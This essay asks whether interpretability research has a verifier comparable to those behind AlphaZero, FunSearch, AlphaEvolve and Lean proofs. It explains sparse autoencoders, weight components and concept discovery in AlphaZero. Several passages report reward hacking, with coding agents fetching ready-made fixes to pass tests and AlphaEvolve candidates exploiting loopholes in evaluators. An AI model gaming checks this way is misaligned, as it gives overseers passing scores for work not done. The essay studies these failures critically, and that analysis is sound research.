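# Whether interpretability has a verifier like those behind machine discovery in games and mathematics

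## What a verifier is, and what interpretability takes apart

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by studying the computations inside it. A neural network turns lists of numbers into other lists of numbers through many steps of simple arithmetic, and what it does depends on its weights (also called parameters), the numbers that training adjusts. The weights have no labels, so researchers begin by dividing the network into parts to study one at a time, but they disagree on what the parts should be. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, propose a fairly new kind of part for language models, the networks that predict text. They start by admitting that it is "not obvious how best to decompose neural networks".

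Researchers have begun to hand some of this work to agents, language models that use software tools and run experiments on their own. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that tested ten of them, describes recent agents that explain known parts, propose candidates and trace how parts interact. A more ambitious hope is that agents will invent better kinds of part than people have. Automated search has made discoveries in other fields. AlphaZero taught itself chess, and FunSearch and AlphaEvolve found new mathematical constructions. In each case a program scored every attempt. A chess program can check whether it has won by applying the rules to the board. It is much less clear what test an interpretability agent could use to show that a proposed division of a network is better than the old one.

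### Three kinds of verifier

A verifier is a procedure that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate without human judgement. The candidate may be a game, a proof, a program or, in principle, a way of dividing up a network.

The simplest verifier is a win condition, a rule that ends a game and decides the result, such as checkmate in chess. The result applies to the whole game, so a learning system has to work out which of its moves contributed to it.

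A proof checker takes a proof written in a formal language and confirms that every step follows from earlier ones by permitted rules. Program verifiers similarly check software against a written specification. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes a language model trained on the verdicts of such a verifier. Its success rate on unseen problems from DafnyBench, a collection of program-verification tasks, rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. The paper calls program verifiers "an unusually honest source of reward", but its training scheme also includes an integrity audit that can override the verifier. A verifier establishes only that a program meets its specification, so a program can pass even if the specification is bad.

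A scoring function returns a number instead of a pass or fail. In his July 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives an example from AlphaEvolve, which is to find the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side 1. A short program can confirm that none of the eleven overlap or stick out, and the score is the side length of the outer hexagon. A shorter side is a better answer, regardless of whether a person or a machine found it.

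### What makes a verifier crisp

The checkmate rule and the hexagon program run without supervision. They are also crisp verifiers, meaning that they have, or nearly have, the seven properties below. Wei's essay lists five criteria for tasks that AI systems can readily learn to solve, and most of them correspond to properties on this list.

| Property | What it requires | Closest criterion in Wei's essay |
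|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | The rule does not change once the search has begun | Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is |
| Automatic | A program gives the verdict | None; a person does the checking in some of his examples |
| Cheap | The search can afford to score very many candidates | Fast (a few seconds each) and scalable (many at once) |
| Repeatable | The same candidate always gets the same verdict | Low noise, in part |
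| Graded | Near misses score above hopeless attempts, which gives the search a direction | Continuous reward |
| Hard to fool | No bad candidate scores well | None |
| Identical with the goal | The score is the thing wanted, not a sign of it | Low noise, in a weaker form: close correlation with quality |

Gradedness is the most flexible of the seven requirements. A single chess game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, but a player's average result over many games is graded finely enough to guide improvement. Wei makes the same point about benchmarks whose individual answers are either right or wrong.

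The last two rows matter most for interpretability. Wei asks that the check correlate with quality as tightly as possible. Correlation is enough for ranking a handful of honest attempts, but it may not be enough for a search that produces thousands of candidates and keeps the highest scorers, because such a search also collects candidates whose high scores don't reflect their quality. Researchers call this reward hacking when a candidate raises its score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the work the score was meant to measure.

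*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) gives a clear example from coding agents, which were trained to fix bugs in real software with a test suite as the verifier. One model passed the tests in 60% of its training runs overall, but in 72% of the runs where it had fetched a ready-made solution instead of working one out, so the tests rewarded the shortcut. The team then filtered out tasks whose tests did not match their instructions and monitored how the agents behaved. Across three benchmark variants, the rate of passes obtained through such shortcuts fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the rate of clean passes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The team draws the strong conclusion that every verifier is only a proxy for human intent and that developers must keep rebuilding it as agents improve. If that were true everywhere, no verifier could be both fixed in advance and identical to the goal.

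It does not seem to hold for chess or for the hexagons. In both, the goal is formally defined from the start, and the verifier applies that definition. A software repair differs because its goal depends partly on what the person who asked for it had in mind. Finding "a better way to understand this network" seems more like the repair than like the hexagons, at least until someone defines "better".

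The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), gives a shorter list: a task suits this sort of training if its environment is resettable, efficient and rewardable. Interpretability does well on the first two criteria but lacks the reward. An agent can copy a network, alter it, run it many times and restore the original, which is more than a biologist can do with a brain.

Wei's "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. His evidence is that nearly all the popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years were easy to verify, and AI systems have since solved most of them. But benchmarks that are hard to verify would struggle to become popular, as he notes, so this record contains few failures to learn from. The law also predicts slow progress, rather than none, where checking is hard. Wei adds that work done beforehand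 can make checking easier, as an answer key does for a mathematics competition. Several of the proposals for scoring interpretability amount to attempts to write an answer key.

### The parts, in one small network

A unit of analysis is the kind of part into which an explanation divides a network, such as a neuron or a circuit. A decomposition is a particular division into such units. A toy network that *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) uses as a test case can show the main kinds of decomposition side by side. The network has five inputs, two numbers in the middle and five outputs, and its task is to reproduce its inputs. Its output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where x is the list of inputs, W is a table of weights with two rows and five columns, b is a list of constants called biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

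The two middle numbers are the network's activations, the values it computes between input and output. Each column of W is an arrow in the plane, and training can arrange the five arrows as a regular pentagon. If each arrow has length 1 and only input 1 is on, at full strength, the middle pair is (1, 0), and multiplying by Wᵀ gives 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Adding a bias of −0.31 to every output and applying ReLU sets all the outputs to 0 except the first, which is 0.69 (longer arrows would bring it closer to 1). Researchers call this packing of five inputs into two numbers superposition. It works because the inputs are rarely on together, and it can fail when they are. For example, inputs 1 and 3 at full strength produce the same middle pair as input 2 at strength 0.62.

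The most obvious unit is the neuron, a single position in the list of activations. The toy network has two in the middle. The first takes the values 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31 as the five inputs come on in turn, so a value of −0.81 fits inputs 3 and 4 equally well. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call a neuron polysemantic when it responds strongly to several distinct concepts and affects the network's behaviour on each. Polysemantic neurons are a large part of why researchers looked for other units.

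A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second, smaller network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) gives the standard form. The SAE computes a list z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc) from an activation h, where the function σ helps to keep most entries at zero, and then rebuilds the activation as W_dec z + b_dec. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises activity in z. Each entry of the dictionary is a latent, often called a feature. For the toy network, an SAE with five latents could store the five arrows, and input 1 alone would then switch on one latent. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active at once. Barez and colleagues require a feature to predict the presence of a concept and to causally affect how the network expresses it, so by their standard a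 latent is only a candidate feature until someone has tested it.

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections said to carry out one behaviour. The toy network has ten connections into the middle layer and ten out of it. The behaviour "output 1 responds to input 1" needs only one bias and two of these connections, one from input 1 to the first middle number and one from there to output 1. The second middle number plays no part, because input 1 alone leaves it at zero and output 1 gives it no weight. To test a proposed circuit, a researcher can replace the activity outside it with reference values and check whether the behaviour remains. The nodes of a circuit may be neurons, larger blocks of the network or SAE latents, so researchers have usually chosen another unit of analysis before they draw a circuit.

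Weight components divide up the weights instead of the activations. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey look for simple matrices that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible mattering on any given input. A component does not matter on an input if switching it off, wholly or in part, leaves the output unchanged. In the toy network the right answer is five matrices, each containing one column of W and zeros elsewhere, because a column does nothing when its input is off. The method had room for twenty components, of which five matched the columns almost exactly and the other fifteen shrank to nearly nothing. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues have since applied a successor method to a language model with 67 million weights.

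These units all describe the same network, but one is a number, another a direction, another a set of routes and another a matrix. With the toy network, a reader can also check the answer by counting the inputs. That check isn't possible with a language model because, as Chanin puts it, its "true features" are unknown, so researchers use proxy measures instead.

### The argument under test

The case against automated discovery in interpretability has three steps.

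1. The systems that found new things by automated search needed crisp verifiers to do it.
2. Interpretability has no crisp verifier for its units of analysis.
3. So automated agents will refine the units that interpretability already has, and will not invent better ones.

Testing the third step requires first defining the difference between refining a unit and inventing one. An agent that trains an SAE with lower reconstruction error has refined a unit, but it would have invented one if it had proposed weight components when the field had only neurons and SAEs.

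The word "needed" in Step 1 makes a stronger claim than "had" would. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, offers some support for this claim. It finds that verification limits the training of research and coding agents more often than raw capability does. But a system can use a verifier without depending on every one of its properties, so this section starts with what the verifier contributed in AlphaZero, FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and formal proof. Researchers later extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero itself. This case tests whether a clear-cut verifier for a game also provides one for units inside the system that plays it.

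Statements by interpretability researchers support step 2. Barez and colleagues list as an open problem whether explanations of mechanisms have an objective ground truth. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that the findings of such agents are open-ended, can vary substantially from run to run, and often have no established correct explanation to be compared with. The sections on why scores for different units cannot be compared, and on why one network has many valid decompositions, test whether this is a temporary shortage of good measures or a deeper problem.

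Even if both premises are true, step 3 follows only if we also assume that nothing less than a crisp verifier is good enough. A substitute evaluator, an automatic score known to measure the goal only in part, might be good enough. Candidates include benchmarks on networks with known answers, scores for written explanations and for circuits, measures of prediction, compression and proof, and usefulness on a separate task. The sections on these candidates test that assumption. The record of agents that searched against interpretability scores tests step 3 itself, as does the question of whether people or agents can find new units without any automatic score.

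## What the verifier does in AlphaZero, FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and formal proof

These systems use their verifiers at different points and for different purposes, so laying out their procedures makes it easier to judge the claim that they needed crisp verifiers.

### AlphaZero and the result of the game

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go without examples of human play. Its designers gave it the rules of each game, including the win condition, and a neural network with random weights. The network takes a board position s and returns a list p of probabilities for the possible moves and a number v that estimates how the game will end. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the following training loop.

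1. **Search.** Before each move the program explores continuations from the current position, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. It favours moves that it has seldom tried, that p rates as likely and that have led to positions with a high v. The number of visits to each move then gives a new list of probabilities, π.
2. **Play.** The program picks moves for both sides from π until the game ends.
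3. **Score.** The rules turn the final position into a result z, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win.
4. **Train.** The program adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖², and uses the new weights in the next games.

Suppose v was 0.2 in some position and the player to move went on to win. The term (z − v)² is then 0.64, and after a defeat it would have been 1.44, so training pushes v towards the actual result. The term −πᵀ log p pulls the network's initial move probabilities, p, towards the probabilities produced by the search, π. With three legal moves, p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and π = (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), this term is 1.14, and it would fall to 0.80 if p matched π. The last term discourages large weights.

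The result z appears in only one of the three terms. It is a training target that the network learns to predict, and it takes one of three values for a whole game. The tree search chooses moves using p and v, a substitute evaluator whose outputs are random at first. This works because the results of finished games keep correcting v, and because the program can finish a great many games. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to play the games and 64 chips of a newer generation to train the network, over 700,000 updates of 4,096 positions each.

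AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, also used game results to decide which network to keep. After each round of training, the new network played the best earlier one and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of the games. AlphaZero dropped this step and updated a single network continually. It still beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. The match shows that AlphaZero could do without the step, but it doesn't measure how much the step helped AlphaGo Zero, because the two programs differed in other ways too.

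After four hours of training, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess engine whose evaluation rules people had written and tuned. In a 100-game match, the fully trained version won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, while examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. It also found on its own the twelve openings that people play most. The training loss scored game results, with no term for openings or the chess concepts that researchers later extracted from the network. AlphaZero learned both because they helped it win.

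### FunSearch and the cap set

FunSearch, also from Google DeepMind, searches for computer programs, which are proposed by a language model trained to write code. The model's weights stay frozen, so it is never trained on the verifier's verdicts. The best-known result in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, is on the cap set problem. It uses vectors, or lists, of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of these vectors in which no three add up to all zeros when they are added position by position, counting 3 as 0. The problem is to find the largest cap set.

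For n = 2, the vectors (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set of size 4. With (2,2) added, the set is no longer a cap set, because (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) sum to (3,3), which equals (0,0) modulo 3. Nobody knows the size of the largest cap set for any n above 6.

A researcher starts FunSearch with an `evaluate` function and the skeleton of a program. For cap sets, `evaluate` returns the size of a candidate if it is a valid cap set and nothing if it isn't. The skeleton ranks all the vectors by a `priority` function and goes down the ranking, adding each vector that does not complete a forbidden triple. At first `priority` returns zero for everything. In each cycle, FunSearch takes two earlier programs from a database, favouring high scorers, and shows them to the language model in order of score. The model writes a third version of `priority`. An evaluator runs that version, discards it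 if it crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid answer, and otherwise stores it with its score.

FunSearch splits its database of programs into separate populations, called islands, so that the descendants of one early success do not fill it. Every four hours it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each of them with the best program from a surviving island. The results took on the order of a million samples from the model.

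A cap set is a set of vectors in which no three sum to zero. In dimension 8, which has 6,561 vectors, the largest known cap set had 496 until FunSearch found one with 512. The new set is simple to check because, for any two vectors, exactly one third vector would bring their sum to zero. A program can go through the 130,816 pairs in the set and confirm each time that the third vector is missing. This confirms the new record without anyone having to judge the program that built the set, but it does not show that 512 is the maximum. Only 4 of 140 runs found a set of this size, and in dimensions 3 to 7 FunSearch only matched the best known sizes.

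The team then simplified the winning program by hand into a construction a person can follow, with four families of 128 vectors each. On a related problem, the team used what it learned from reading a program to narrow the search. It was looking for admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones and give a lower bound on how fast cap sets can grow with dimension. FunSearch first raised the bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers noticed that the program handled the twelve coordinates in four groups of three, and confirmed that rotating the three coordinates within any one group left the set unchanged. They then told FunSearch to look only for sets with this kind of symmetry. The smaller search space let them reach higher dimensions and a bound of 2.2202.

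This is the closest FunSearch came to inventing a unit of analysis. The search produced an object with an unexpected symmetry. People recognised the symmetry as an idea worth using, and the score confirmed that it was, but `evaluate` could not reward the idea itself.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that FunSearch works best on problems that have an efficient evaluator, a "rich" score that measures improvement rather than just pass or fail, and a program skeleton with one part left to evolve. They placed theorem proving outside its scope because it was unclear how to score a proof that is nearly right.

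### AlphaEvolve and evaluators that fall short of crisp

AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), FunSearch's successor, keeps the same cycle of proposing, scoring and storing programs but loosens most of its limits. FunSearch evolved one function of up to 20 lines, and each candidate had to be scored within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve edits whole files of several hundred lines and can spend around 100 hours of computing on a single candidate. This is practical because stronger language models make better proposals, so AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples where FunSearch used millions. How much computing a verifier can use on each candidate therefore depends on how good the proposals are.

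The user's `evaluate` function may return several scores. Optimising several at once often improved the result on the one the user cared about, perhaps because programs that excel by different standards give the model more varied examples to work from. To save computing, a user can order the tests by difficulty, so that a candidate takes a harder test only if it did well on the easier ones. A language model can also grade qualities that are hard to measure in code, such as simplicity, and those grades can steer the search or remove candidates.

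For mathematical constructions, AlphaEvolve usually evolves programs that search for a construction, rather than evolving the construction directly. Each program has a fixed time, for instance 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far, and is scored on the quality of what it finds. On more than 50 problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. In 11 dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 equal spheres to touch a central one without overlapping. The previous record was 592.

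Novikov and colleagues call the need for an automated evaluator the main limitation of AlphaEvolve, and say that it puts tasks requiring manual experiments out of scope. They don't say that the evaluator must be crisp, and two of their engineering results relied on evaluators that could be wrong. One result was a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The team scored candidate rules in a simulator built from past workloads, which might not predict future ones. They tested the winning rule on more recent workloads before putting it into use, and then found that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. In another project, AlphaEvolve sped up code for attention, a central operation in language models, by 32%. During the search, an automatic test compared each candidate with the original code on random inputs, which can miss a rare error.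 Human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

In both cases a quick, imperfect test did the selecting, and a slower, more trustworthy one made the final check. Later applications also have measurable objectives. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists a model for correcting DNA sequencing that now makes 30% fewer errors in detecting variants, and a network for planning electricity flows that now finds workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14%. These are the company's own figures.

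### Who writes the score

*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest account of mathematicians using such a system. They tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, and it rediscovered the best known answer on most of them and improved on several. The results depended heavily on the choice of verifier, even though every problem had a precise mathematical definition.

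Part of the difficulty was finding a score that could guide the search. One problem was to arrange cylinders so that every pair touches. A continuous score based on distances led to faster and more successful searches than the obvious score, the number of touching cylinders, which gives a pair that almost touches no more credit than a pair that is far apart. Georgiev and colleagues found continuous scores more effective in some cases but did not claim this as a general rule.

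Other verifiers had loopholes that led to reward hacking, which the team calls a "cheating phenomenon". Typically, the verifier checked a condition at only a finite number of points when it had to hold everywhere. For example, if a function must never be negative but the program checks it only on a grid, a candidate can dip below zero between grid points and still score well.

Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, saw the same thing when they gave AlphaEvolve to 11 outside mathematicians, who ran more than 2,300 experiments over three months. One participant reported a candidate that had defined its own kind of list and redefined "length" for it. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluation function, but a function that measures an answer by its length would accept whatever number such a list supplied. The interface included an agent that checked each set-up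 for known loopholes before a run. It caught many of the common ones, but new ones still appeared during the searches.

The participants also changed their objectives. One wanted a small set of flat surfaces, called hyperplanes, that together cut every edge of a figure, but the search had stalled because the scoring gave no credit for near misses. Giving partial credit was an obvious remedy, but the participant warned that cutting 99% of the edges is a very different problem from cutting them all. A member of the development team suggested a heavy penalty for missed edges, so that the search could pass through incomplete answers without settling on one. Bäuerle and colleagues, who built the interface they were studying, conclude that users typically discover their precise objective by running experiments.

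*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (Bérczi, 2026) reports on three open conjectures that the mathematician Gergely Bérczi explored with AlphaEvolve. He calls the evaluation code "immutable mathematics", since changing it changes the meaning of the experiment. His evaluators combine hard constraints, which a candidate must satisfy to count at all, with partial credit for progress. Without partial credit, he writes, the search tends to stagnate or exploit loopholes. He also scrambled the labels on each test case several times and kept the worst score, so that a program could not succeed by exploiting an arbitrary labelling. He ran about ten experiments per problem, though, and between them he improved the test sets and closed loopholes. The resulting programs support new conjectures but do not prove them, because passing a finite set of tests does not guarantee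 that a program works in other cases.

The verifier is therefore "fixed in advance" only within a single run. Over a whole project, mathematicians rewrote their verifiers repeatedly. They could recognise solutions that exploited a flaw in the verifier because the problem had a definition that did not depend on the code. For example, if a problem requires a non-negative function, a function that dips below zero is not a solution, whatever its score. Verifiers are harder to repair in a field without such a definition.

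Expertise also mattered in the proposals. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when used by someone who knew the subject. In one experiment, a small hint was enough. The task was to find the smallest possible Nikodym set, which is a set of points on a grid such that every grid point lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. For a grid of q by q points, where q is the square of a prime, AlphaEvolve at first found sets that left out only about q log q of the q² points. The team kept the same verifier and told AlphaEvolve that about q^(3/2) points could be left out, without saying how. It immediately found sets that left out a number on that order, and eventually matched the best known size. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, this increases the number of points left out from about 94,000 to about 1.03 million.

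A good verifier can partly make up for weak proposals. On one problem about inequalities, the cheapest way to beat the published record was to run a small language model many times, for a few dollars in total. But the same model could not find the most elaborate Nikodym sets. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve excels at constructions within reach of current mathematics that people had missed because they lacked the time to find the right combination of standard ideas. They think it is probably the wrong tool where progress needs deep new insight.

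That judgement concerns the system as it was in 2025, and better language models may change it. But these mathematicians had verifiers nearly as good as a verifier can be, and they still reported that most of what the search found was closer to refinement than to invention. If agents fail to invent new units for neural networks, the lack of a verifier may not be the only reason.

### What a proof checker certifies

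A proof can cover infinitely many cases, unlike a score, which covers only the examples it was computed on. People write mathematical definitions, theorems and proofs in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker.

Georgiev and colleagues used Lean at the end of a chain of tools. They asked AlphaEvolve for small Kakeya sets, which are sets of points on a grid that contain a complete line in every direction. The grid has p points along each side, where p is a prime, and lines that leave one side re-enter at the opposite one. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Deep Think, a reasoning system from Google DeepMind, derived a formula for its size, p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8, and wrote a proof. The team compared such formulas with the actual sizes for several primes, and the agreement made the proof more believable.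 For p = 5, the formula and a direct count both give 53 of the grid's 125 points. AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, then turned the proof into Lean code, which established the result for every such prime.

The last step was possible because the proof was elementary and Lean's library of existing mathematics, mathlib, already contained everything the proof needed. In four dimensions the proof involved more advanced mathematics and was too hard for AlphaProof. There was also no exact formula to compare with counted sizes, so the mathematicians checked the proof by hand, as they did in five dimensions.

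An accepted Lean proof certifies that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement is the one its author intended. For example, a line through the point a in direction b consists of the points a + tb for all values of t. If someone defining a Kakeya set in Lean wrote "for some t" by mistake, any single point would satisfy the definition, and Lean would correctly accept a proof that the smallest Kakeya set has one member.

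A reader can catch an error like that by checking only the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof. Known results can help too. Mathematicians have proved that the smallest two-dimensional Kakeya set for p = 5 has 17 points, so a definition that allows a set of size 1 must be wrong. People still have to check whether a definition matches what was intended and decide whether a theorem was worth proving.

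### Filter, guide and training target

The verifier has three roles across these systems. It filters candidates, rejecting bad ones and confirming the one that people finally accept. It guides the search by determining which candidates to build on. It also provides a training target for updating the weights of the network that proposes candidates.

| System | Filter | Guide | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|
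| AlphaZero | None during training; AlphaGo Zero had one | The network's own estimates, p and v | The result z |
| FunSearch | Discards programs that fail or give invalid answers | The score decides which programs the model sees | None; the model is frozen |
| AlphaEvolve | Staged tests, sometimes followed by human checks | One or more scores, sometimes with a language model's grades | None in the loop itself |
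| Lean | Accepts or rejects a proof | None; it gives no credit for near misses | Possible, as with the program verifier that trained a model on DafnyBench-style problems |

A filter has to be hard to fool and its test has to match the goal almost exactly, but it can be slow, since it may need to judge only the final candidates. Human experts were the filter for the attention code and for the Kakeya proofs in four and five dimensions. A guide has to use little compute and give graded scores, but it can be wrong fairly often if something more reliable corrects it. AlphaZero's v, for example, began as noise, and the penalty for missed edges was never what the mathematician wanted. Errors in a training target are more dangerous because the proposing network learns them, as happened with the coding agents in *The Verification Horizon*, which were trained on tests that rewarded a shortcut.

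Step 1 of the argument therefore holds only in a weaker form. Each search had some check that it could not bypass, whether a rule of chess, a sum that must not be zero or a measurement on real machines, but much of the guidance came from evaluators that were only roughly right. Interpretability already has rough evaluators. An SAE's reconstruction error is automatic, finely graded and quick to compute, and it could already guide a search. The field would still need a filter that can reject the winning decomposition if it is no better than the old one.

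## How new concepts in AlphaZero were scored

The rules of chess determine who won a game, but not whether "king safety" is a good concept or whether an idea inside AlphaZero's network is a better one. AlphaZero's training never rewarded it for having a concept, so researchers had to extract its concepts afterwards and judge them by other tests.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for existing human concepts in the network. They wrote each concept as a function of the board, such as one that returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts the function's value from the network's activations, and scored the concept by the probe's accuracy on new positions. Many human concepts scored well, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game.

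This kind of score measures agreement with a known concept, not usefulness in play. Probes for the Stockfish engine's measure of threats became more accurate early in AlphaZero's training, then less accurate as AlphaZero continued to improve. Ranking versions of AlphaZero by probe accuracy would therefore have put a weaker version above a stronger one.

Game results also do not fully determine which moves AlphaZero learns to prefer. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black has two replies that many experts consider equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times. Two of the resulting networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the remaining two favoured the other reply almost as strongly.

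### Finding a concept vector

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for concepts that people did not have. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a vector with one entry for each activation in a layer of the network.

The search for new concepts began with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program preferred different moves. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale of playing strength, so the stronger should score about 61% against the weaker. A disagreement between them may reflect something AlphaZero learned late in training.

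For each position, AlphaZero's tree search supplies the continuation it chose and others that it valued less or visited less often. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activations after t moves of the chosen continuation, and z⁻ₜ the activations after t moves of an inferior one. The method looks for the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute entries such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t.

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Keeping the sum of the vector's entries small tends to set most of them to zero, so the vector picks out only a few activations.

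Suppose a layer has two activations. They are (3, 1) and then (4, 3) along the chosen continuation, and (2, 2) and then (3, 2) along the inferior one. The first activation is higher in the chosen continuation both times, while the second is lower once and higher once. A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequality as written, so suppose the two sides must differ by at least 1. The smallest solution is then v = (1, 0), which keeps the first activation and ignores the second.

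The layers that Schut and colleagues searched have 16,384 activations each, so a vector is far more likely to fit by chance. To reduce this risk, they added inferior continuations that branch off later in the line, each of which rules out some vectors. They also reversed the inequality for plans that work by keeping something low, such as the risk of losing a piece.

### Teaching a student network

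Many of these vectors represent familiar concepts or apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues filtered them by teachability, which is whether another player can learn the concept from examples and apply it to new ones.

1. **Collect prototypes.** A program searches for other positions in which the same vector satisfies the same inequalities, and divides them at random into a training set and a test set.
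2. **Choose a student.** The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero, the latest one that picks the same move as the final version on fewer than 20% of the prototypes.
3. **Teach.** Training adjusts the student's move probabilities towards the final version's on the training set.
4. **Test.** The score is how often student and teacher choose the same move on the test set.

As a control, a second student was trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, with AlphaZero's moves attached, because training on any of a much stronger player's moves should help. Students trained on prototypes improved much more on the test set. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they performed as well on the concept as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play.

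Students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did. Part of the gain may therefore come from prototypes being good general lessons, so a high teachability score does not establish that the student learned one distinct idea.

According to Schut and colleagues, the way they chose the student removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

### Comparing concepts with human games

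The remaining concepts went through a test of novelty. Schut and colleagues fed positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero's network and recorded the activations. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then gave a set of basic directions for each collection. The novelty score compares how well the two sets can rebuild a concept vector:

novelty = (error using k human directions) − (error using k AlphaZero directions).

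For example, suppose the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8) and k = 1. If the human direction is (1, 0), it can reproduce only the first entry, which leaves a squared error of 0.64. If the AlphaZero direction is (0, 1), the error is 0.36, so the novelty score is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. A concept passed if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every value of k tested. This filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first one, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both.

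The same activations gave some evidence that there were new concepts to find. In one of the two layers searched, activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, while those from an equal number of positions in human games spanned 7,857.

But a positive novelty score is weak evidence that no person knows a concept. In the example, the human direction still captured part of the vector. The comparison also covers only what grandmasters played, as represented in AlphaZero's network, and players may understand ideas they seldom use. Schut and colleagues chose this measure to avoid subjective judgements of novelty, and they acknowledge that a discovered concept may be closely related to known ones.

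### The test with four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then took the student's place. Each first tried to find the best move in a set of prototypes, then saw the same positions with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new prototypes of the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. Each player had three or four concepts, with four positions per concept in each phase, and no two players had the same set.

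| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Together, the players went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The journal article reports a gain of 6 points for the fourth player, but the counts give 9.

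Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 positions per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. The average matches their counts, but the standard error is too small, because eight gains and two losses that add up to 11 positions imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The average would still be up to 2.7 standard errors above zero, but that calculation assumes the thirteen concepts are independent, and they came from only four people. A cruder check ignores the sizes of the changes. If gains and losses were equally likely, at least eight of ten changes would be gains about 5% of the time.

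The larger problem is that the grandmasters had no control group. A counterpart to the student network studied random positions, but no grandmaster did. The players might have improved because they learned the concepts, the second batch happened to be easier, or they noticed that AlphaZero's answers tended to be surprising and started looking for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues raise this last possibility themselves, though they think it is less likely with experienced players, and they call the study a proof of concept. The results show that very strong players can come to agree with AlphaZero more often after a short period of study, but they can't show that the players learned a particular vector.

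"Correct" also meant agreeing with AlphaZero, whose preferred move may not be the best one. In chess, a player who doubts that move can test it against an alternative by playing on from each and comparing the results.

Some wider evidence suggests that people learn from such systems. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites research by Shin and colleagues that found human Go players improved after superhuman programs appeared. That evidence concerns playing strength and does not isolate the concepts behind the improvement.

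### Teachability as a score for a unit

Teachability has several properties of a crisp verifier. A program can compute it without human judgement, it gives a graded result, and nobody has to know or name the concept beforehand. A probe, by contrast, can find only concepts that a researcher has already defined. An automated search could use teachability to choose among thousands of unfamiliar candidates, and Schut and colleagues did this on a small scale.

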